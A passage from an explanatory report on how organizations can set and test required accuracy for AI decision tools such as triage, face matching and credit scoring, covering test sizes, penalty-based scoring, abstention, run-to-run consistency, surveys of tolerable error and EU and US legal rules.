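
Telling people to be careful is less reliable. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) reports that warnings helped in a made-up medical task. But when Naser and colleagues told participants to ignore the similarity percentages beside each face, those who saw one face at a time made many more side-by-side comparisons and were no more accurate. Explaining an AI system's output doesn't consistently reduce automation bias either, and sometimes makes people trust a wrong recommendation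 more, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education.

An organization that relies on human review can measure how well its reviewers catch errors. White and colleagues suggest planting known matches in the lists that passport staff check. A police force could plant known false matches, and a hospital could plant old cases in which the model was wrong, provided someone removes the planted cases before anyone acts on them. If staff miss 60% of the planted errors, the organization should expect review to remove less than half of the real ones.

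## Setting the required accuracy: surveys, test sizes and legal rules

An organization that knows how many of a model's errors its reviewers catch still has to decide how many errors it can accept. It should decide before testing the model, because people who have seen the results will be tempted to call them good enough.

### From a harm to a test

Suppose a hospital is considering a triage tool that would send some patients home before they see a doctor. The hospital could work out how accurate the tool must be, and how to test it, in four steps.

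1. It names the harm and who bears it. The worst error is to send home a patient who has an emergency. The patient bears the harm, while the hospital gets a shorter queue.
2. It sets a tolerable rate, both per decision and per year. An error rate of 1% may sound low, but if the tool sends home 20,000 patients a year, it means 200 missed emergencies. If the hospital could defend at most two a year, the limit is 0.01%.
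3. It decides for which patients the limit must hold: everyone on average, or also groups such as the very old.
4. It calculates how many cases the test needs.

The choice of two a year is a judgement, which the hospital can inform by finding out how many emergencies its nurses already send home. The yearly figure needs rechecking whenever use of the tool grows. If ten such hospitals adopt it, each patient's risk stays the same, but there may be 20 missed emergencies a year.

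For the last step, suppose the tool is wrong about a share *p* of the patients it sends home. The probability that it makes no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The hospital wants a tool with an error rate at the limit to have at most a 5% chance of making no errors in the test, so it needs (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* of about 3/*p*. A limit of 1% requires about 300 cases, and the hospital's limit of 0.01% requires about 30,000. Only patients whom the tool would have sent home count as cases, and the hospital has to know what happened to each of them.

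A test that allows no errors also rejects many good tools. With a limit of 1% and 300 cases, a tool with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of passing. Allowing up to five errors in about 1,050 cases gives the same protection against a bad tool and raises the good tool's chance of passing to 57%. The hospital has to fix the number of cases and the number of errors allowed in advance. If it can keep adding cases until the result looks acceptable, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

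The choice of group can matter more than the choice of limit. A tool with an overall error rate of 0.01% could have a 1% error rate in a group that makes up one in a hundred patients, if it makes no errors on anyone else. A random sample of 30,000 would include about 300 patients from that group, enough to show only that their error rate is below 1%. To show that the tool meets the 0.01% limit for this group, the hospital would need 30,000 cases from the group alone. Most hospitals don't have that many, so they must either accept a weaker guarantee for small groups or have a doctor see those patients.

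### Why a cost ratio asks for more cases

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gets numbers about three times as large. The paper covers tests in which people try to make an AI model produce something harmful, but the arithmetic also applies to triage. Suppose releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one. Release is then justified only if the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1 to 100. If the odds were even before the test, a clean result has to be at least 100 times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one to justify release.

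| Error rate to rule out | Clean cases needed for 95% confidence | Clean cases needed at a cost ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 92,097 |

Part of the difference comes from the strength of evidence. A model that never errs is 20 times as likely to produce a clean test at 95% confidence as a model with an error rate at the limit. Raising that ratio to 100 multiplies the number of cases by about 1.5. The rest comes from Kaur's definition of a safe model, which has an error rate of half the limit rather than zero. Such a model also makes errors, so a clean test distinguishes it less well from an unsafe one, which doubles the number of cases.

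The smaller numbers are correct but easy to misread. They limit the probability that a bad tool will pass, not the probability that a tool is bad once it has passed. Suppose a tool's true error rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. After 299 cases without an error, there is still an 18% probability that the rate is 1%, which may be too high if a missed emergency would do great harm. But a hospital with good evidence from elsewhere needs less evidence from its own test. If the odds are already 10 to 1 that the tool is safe, Kaur's method requires only 458 cases without an error at the 1% limit.

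All these numbers assume independent cases, but Kaur points out that test-writers often produce many versions of one template. With ten versions of each template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, 300 cases are equivalent to about 158 independent ones. The unit of counting also matters. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 harmful prompts and reported that its model Claude 2 gave a response judged worse than a standard refusal for 4 of the prompts. Kaur calculates that the rate per prompt could be from 0.3% to 3.1%. Nobody can recover the rate per response, which matters more to users because they receive individual responses.

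A test without errors also gives no evidence of how the tool performs on patients unlike those tested. If no test patient had a heart attack with unusual symptoms, the tool could pass and still miss every such heart attack in practice.

### When the limit is too low to test

Some limits are too strict for any such test to verify. Rabanser and colleagues report that US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence by flying alone would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft, so engineers have to rely on evidence about the parts and how they fail together.

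Police could do something similar for wrongful arrests. Suppose they want at most one per 100,000 face searches. A direct test would mean following 300,000 searches to the end. Instead, they could show that at most 1% of searches return a stranger, which takes 300 clean searches, and that at most 0.1% of those strangers get past the officers' checks, which takes 3,000 false matches. Multiplying the two gives the required limit. The multiplication is valid only if the police test the checks on strangers whom the software really returned, since these look more like the suspect than strangers picked at random. (Each figure has a 5% chance of being too optimistic, so the combined confidence is closer to 90%.)

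Testers can also look for cases that are likely to expose a bad model. In an illustration from Kaur, a team of experts would make 90% of unsafe models fail but only 10% of safe ones. If a model passes this test, the odds that it is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. At an error rate of 0.1%, it would take about 4,400 ordinary test cases to reduce the odds by the same factor. For a triage tool, this might mean testing it on heart attacks that doctors nearly missed. Such a test can reveal a bad tool with few cases, but it doesn't measure the error rate among ordinary patients.

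### Scoring wrong answers by what they cost

A test can also reflect the stakes in how it scores each answer. Plain accuracy gives no credit for saying "I don't know", so a model that guesses will always score at least as well as one that admits it is unsure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes a different scoring rule, which the test-maker states in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a chosen level of confidence. If the model's probability of being right is *p*, answering has an expected score of

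*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. This is the threshold formula in the form of an exam. A wrong answer costs 1 point if the required confidence is 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 at 90%. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the 75% level, apparently by mistake.)

Suppose Model C answers all 100 questions in a test and gets 80 right. Model D abstains on 40 and gets 57 of the other 60 right.

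| Required confidence | Cost of a wrong answer | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain accuracy) | 0 | 80 | 57 |
| 50% | 1 | 60 | 54 |
| 75% | 3 | 20 | 48 |
| 90% | 9 | −100 | 30 |

C is better for a quiz, but D is better when an error has serious consequences. At 90%, using C is far worse than using no model.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried the rule on four leading models of late 2025, using 4,326 short factual questions. The models abstained more often when the stated confidence level was higher. But at the 75% and 90% levels, all four scored below zero, so a model that always abstained would have scored higher. The team also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers conflict. Under plain accuracy, this lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42, so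 a developer who chose by that measure would have rejected the safeguard. But it raised the score from 0.18 to 0.30 when the question stated that an error would lose 1 point.

The 2025 paper says that matching the penalty to real-world harm is impractical for a general benchmark, because the harm depends on the use, and that the levels can be somewhat arbitrary. That is reasonable for comparing models. But a hospital buying a triage tool knows how the tool will be used, so it can't justify an arbitrary penalty on those grounds.

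The rule gives a model a reason to abstain, but as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes, it doesn't ensure that the model can accurately estimate its chance of being right. Smaller models may not respond to the stakes at all. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. With the required confidence at 75%, adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate, which should have risen, by less than one percentage point. The models were responding to the wording instead of the penalty, so a buyer who saw only the 91% might have overestimated their caution.

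It may be safer to take the model's confidence and apply the threshold outside the model. Moon found that this worked well at the 50% level when the confidence had been calibrated on the same kind of questions. At 75%, a threshold calibrated on one set of questions and applied to another did worse than offering the option to abstain. So a hospital would have to calibrate the tool on its own patients.

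### Who is left undecided

The scoring rule gives abstention zero points, but someone still has to handle the case. Abstaining does little harm if a nurse sees the patient at once, but it can be as dangerous as a wrong decision if the patient goes to the back of a queue. A loan applicant whom a model does not score may wait weeks for a manual review or never get one, which amounts to a refusal. For a suspect, a face search that returns nobody is usually the best result, but the victim's case may go unsolved.

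The score can include a penalty for leaving someone undecided. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 9 and abstaining loses 2, answering gives the better expected score whenever the probability of being right is above 70%. Without the penalty for abstaining, that threshold would be 90%. How well a high threshold works therefore depends on the arrangements for people who don't get an answer.

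Abstention can also make a tool look more accurate than it is. Model D answered only 60% of cases and was right in 95% of those. An accuracy requirement for such a model needs a limit on how often it can abstain, and the limit should apply to each group separately. Otherwise a lender could meet an accuracy target by declining to score everyone with little credit history.

### Success once and success every time

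Most tests run each case once. Suppose an AI agent handles a task correctly in 95% of runs, and its failures are random. The probability that it succeeds eight times in a row is 0.95⁸, or 66%. To raise that probability to 95%, the agent would have to succeed in 99.4% of single runs. Showing that it does would take about 470 runs without a failure.

If the agent instead fails on the same tasks every time, repetition makes no difference. Only repeated runs can show whether its failures are random or consistent. Someone can notice a random failure by asking the same question again and getting a different answer, but a failure that repeats every time looks like a confident diagnosis.

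Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks. They measured consistency on each task as (2*s* − 1)², where *s* is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five gets only 0.36. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models also did worse when the researchers rephrased the instructions. Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, even though accuracy rose a good deal.

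One of the benchmarks had only 26 usable tasks, all in simulated customer service, so these results provide little evidence about triage or lending. Consistency also doesn't prove quality, since an agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent. But the results show that a buyer can't infer reliability from a higher accuracy score. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review, adds that testers should examine everything an agent does during a task, not only the final result, because its reliability depends on how it acts throughout.

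Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter requirements for systems that act on their own. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable on its own. The distinction makes sense if the reviewer catches the errors, which the experiments on reviewers give reason to doubt. A hospital should therefore relax the requirement only as far as its own reviewers have been shown to reduce errors.

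### How many errors people say they would accept

One possible way to find the tolerable error rate is to ask people. In a Copenhagen hospital, a new AI tool for detecting knee arthritis misclassified its first patient, and the surprised staff wondered how often it was allowed to be wrong. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, surveyed 45 radiologists, radiographers, secretaries and administrators at a morning meeting. They asked first how often human readers may make mistakes, and then "How often may AI models make mistakes when reporting on knee osteoarthritis?" The average answers were 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI.

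Those figures exclude one person, who would have accepted errors in 30% of cases from humans and 80% from AI. Including that answer would raise the AI figure to about 8.4%. In earlier research, human readers had disagreed with experts in 10% to 14% of knee cases, and the tool had been wrong in 13%. The staff therefore wanted the tool to make about half as many errors as it did, and to be at least as accurate as any human reader in that research.

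Specialists in other fields also set a high standard. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (Partridge, Janda and colleagues, 2025) asked 122 Australian dermatologists and trainees what level of error would be acceptable, with options ranging from "superior to the best" dermatologist to "equivalent to the worst". 52% wanted a tool that helps dermatologists diagnose to be at least as good as the best dermatologist, compared with 38% for a tool that non-specialists would use to screen for melanoma. Only 16% of those invited responded, so people with strong views may be over-represented. But an earlier and larger survey, *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence* (2021), found the same pattern, with 80% of specialists wanting AI to be better than the average specialist for decision support and 64% wanting this for screening.

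This seems backwards if tools that act more independently should have to be more accurate, because a dermatologist can overrule the tool and a non-specialist may not be able to. The specialists may have been thinking about what would be useful to them. An expert may see little point in advice from a tool less accurate than they are, whereas a nurse with no training in dermatology could benefit from an average one. The surveys therefore seem to measure what doctors would find worth using at least as much as what would be safe for patients.

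Patients' answers depend on how researchers ask. In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, women in Sweden said in interviews that they would accept a missed cancer from a radiologist much more readily than from AI, because people make mistakes but technology should work. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* (2026), people with an eye disease ranked imaginary services that differed in several ways at once. Some wrote in their comments that AI shouldn't be used at all. But in the rankings, the error rate and a second check mattered much more than whether a human or an AI made the decision, and it hardly mattered which one did the checking.

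The rankings are probably the better guide, because respondents had to give something up. Someone who says that AI should never make a mistake isn't choosing between real options. Suppose human readers are wrong in 10% of cases and a tool is wrong in 8%. If a hospital rejects the tool because its staff would tolerate an error rate of at most 6.8%, it will make two more errors in every 100 cases than it would with the tool.

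There is still a case for holding AI to a stricter standard. Two of the Swedish women pointed out that a radiologist who misses cancers on a bad day affects only a few patients, whereas a flaw in a widely used system can affect everyone it screens. This supports testing AI systems on more cases and limiting errors that repeat, but it does not justify any particular error rate.

None of these answers can set the required accuracy by itself. The Copenhagen question treated missed arthritis and false alarms together, though they do different harm, and the staff who answered it weren't the people the errors would affect. Surveys can show that a hospital will lose people's trust if it adopts a tool less accurate than its doctors. They can also reveal disagreement about how much harm each kind of error does, which the hospital should settle before the test.

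### Laws that prescribe a procedure

Lawmakers have mostly avoided setting an error rate. The EU's AI Act lists uses it treats as high-risk, including identifying people remotely by their faces, judging creditworthiness and triaging emergency patients. Article 15 requires systems for these uses to have an "appropriate level of accuracy", which their makers must declare in the instructions. Article 9 requires makers to test the systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand, but the makers choose the thresholds themselves.

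For remote face identification, the Act also bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate. Police may not base a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone solely on such a match. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An amending package, the "digital omnibus", moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

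EU data protection law already gives loan applicants some protection. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. Such decisions are lawful only in limited circumstances, for example if they are necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the applicant can also demand human review, give her own view and contest the result. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month. The court ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how their data led to the result, and that handing over a formula isn't enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how different data would have changed the result. This could help an applicant find a mistake in her file,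 but neither ruling limits how often a score may be wrong.

In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ties the amount of evidence an AI model needs to the model's risk. The guidance covers models that companies use to support claims about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Risk depends on the model's influence, meaning its weight relative to other evidence, and on the consequences of a wrong decision. In one of the agency's examples, a drug can have a life-threatening side effect, and the company uses a model alone to decide which trial participants can go home without monitoring. Influence and consequences are both high, so the company needs stronger evidence that the model works. If it doesn't have enough, it can test the model further or reduce the model's influence by adding another source of evidence. The guidance doesn't cover hospital triage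 tools, but the same reasoning would fit them well.

Several American states restrict the use of face matches in arrests. Washington State doesn't let police use a match as the sole basis for probable cause, and Maryland, where police arrested Kimberlee Williams in 2021, has since required independent supporting evidence. ID Tech reports that a New Jersey committee has advanced a bill limiting the use of matches in arrest warrants. *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software* (Janoski, 2026) reports that sponsors of bills there want to understand how police use the technology before they decide what safeguards it needs. The protection such rules give depends largely on whether a line-up counts as enough supporting evidence, which it no longer does in Detroit.

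### Numbers or procedures?

Regulators do sometimes set numerical standards. The limit in aviation is one failure in a billion hours, and Britain's College of Policing suggests that at most 0.1% of the people who pass a live camera should trigger a false alert. In 2018, the FDA authorized IDx-DR, a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the images. The company had tested it in a trial whose targets, set in advance, were to detect the disease in 85% of patients who had it and clear 82.5% of those who didn't. The system achieved about 87% and 91%.

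A target that allows the system to miss 15% of cases would be unacceptable for heart attacks. It is more acceptable here because the disease usually develops slowly and patients can be tested again a year later. The number makes sense only for that disease, population and use. A general law would have to set hundreds of such numbers, and many would soon be out of date. A fixed number also gives companies a reason to test their systems on easy cases. And a police force could meet the College of Policing's limit and still find that most of its alerts were wrong.

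The best argument for numerical limits is that they are harder to loosen or reinterpret. British police chiefs could lower their match threshold a month after raising it partly because no rule limited how many strangers a search could return. A phrase like "appropriate level of accuracy" leaves a similar decision to people who gain from the system and rarely suffer from its errors. A company that fails a test against a numerical limit also can't claim afterwards that it met the limit.

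A required procedure can protect an individual in a way that no error rate can. A rule that police must check a suspect's whereabouts protects a man whom the software has wrongly matched, even if the software is right about nearly everyone else. The rule works without anyone knowing the base rate, and it stays useful when the software changes. But people can follow a procedure without catching the error. If a rule requires two officers to review a match and each only glances at the same pair of photographs, both may make the same mistake.

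For decisions as serious as an arrest, it seems best to require both accurate software and a review procedure, and to set a required accuracy for each. A law that requires two reviewers could also require evidence that they catch false matches. To show with 95% confidence that a pair of reviewers accepts fewer than one false match in ten, a police force could plant 29 false matches among its real cases and check that the pair rejects them all. Judging by the experiments on reviewers, many pairs would fail even this small test.
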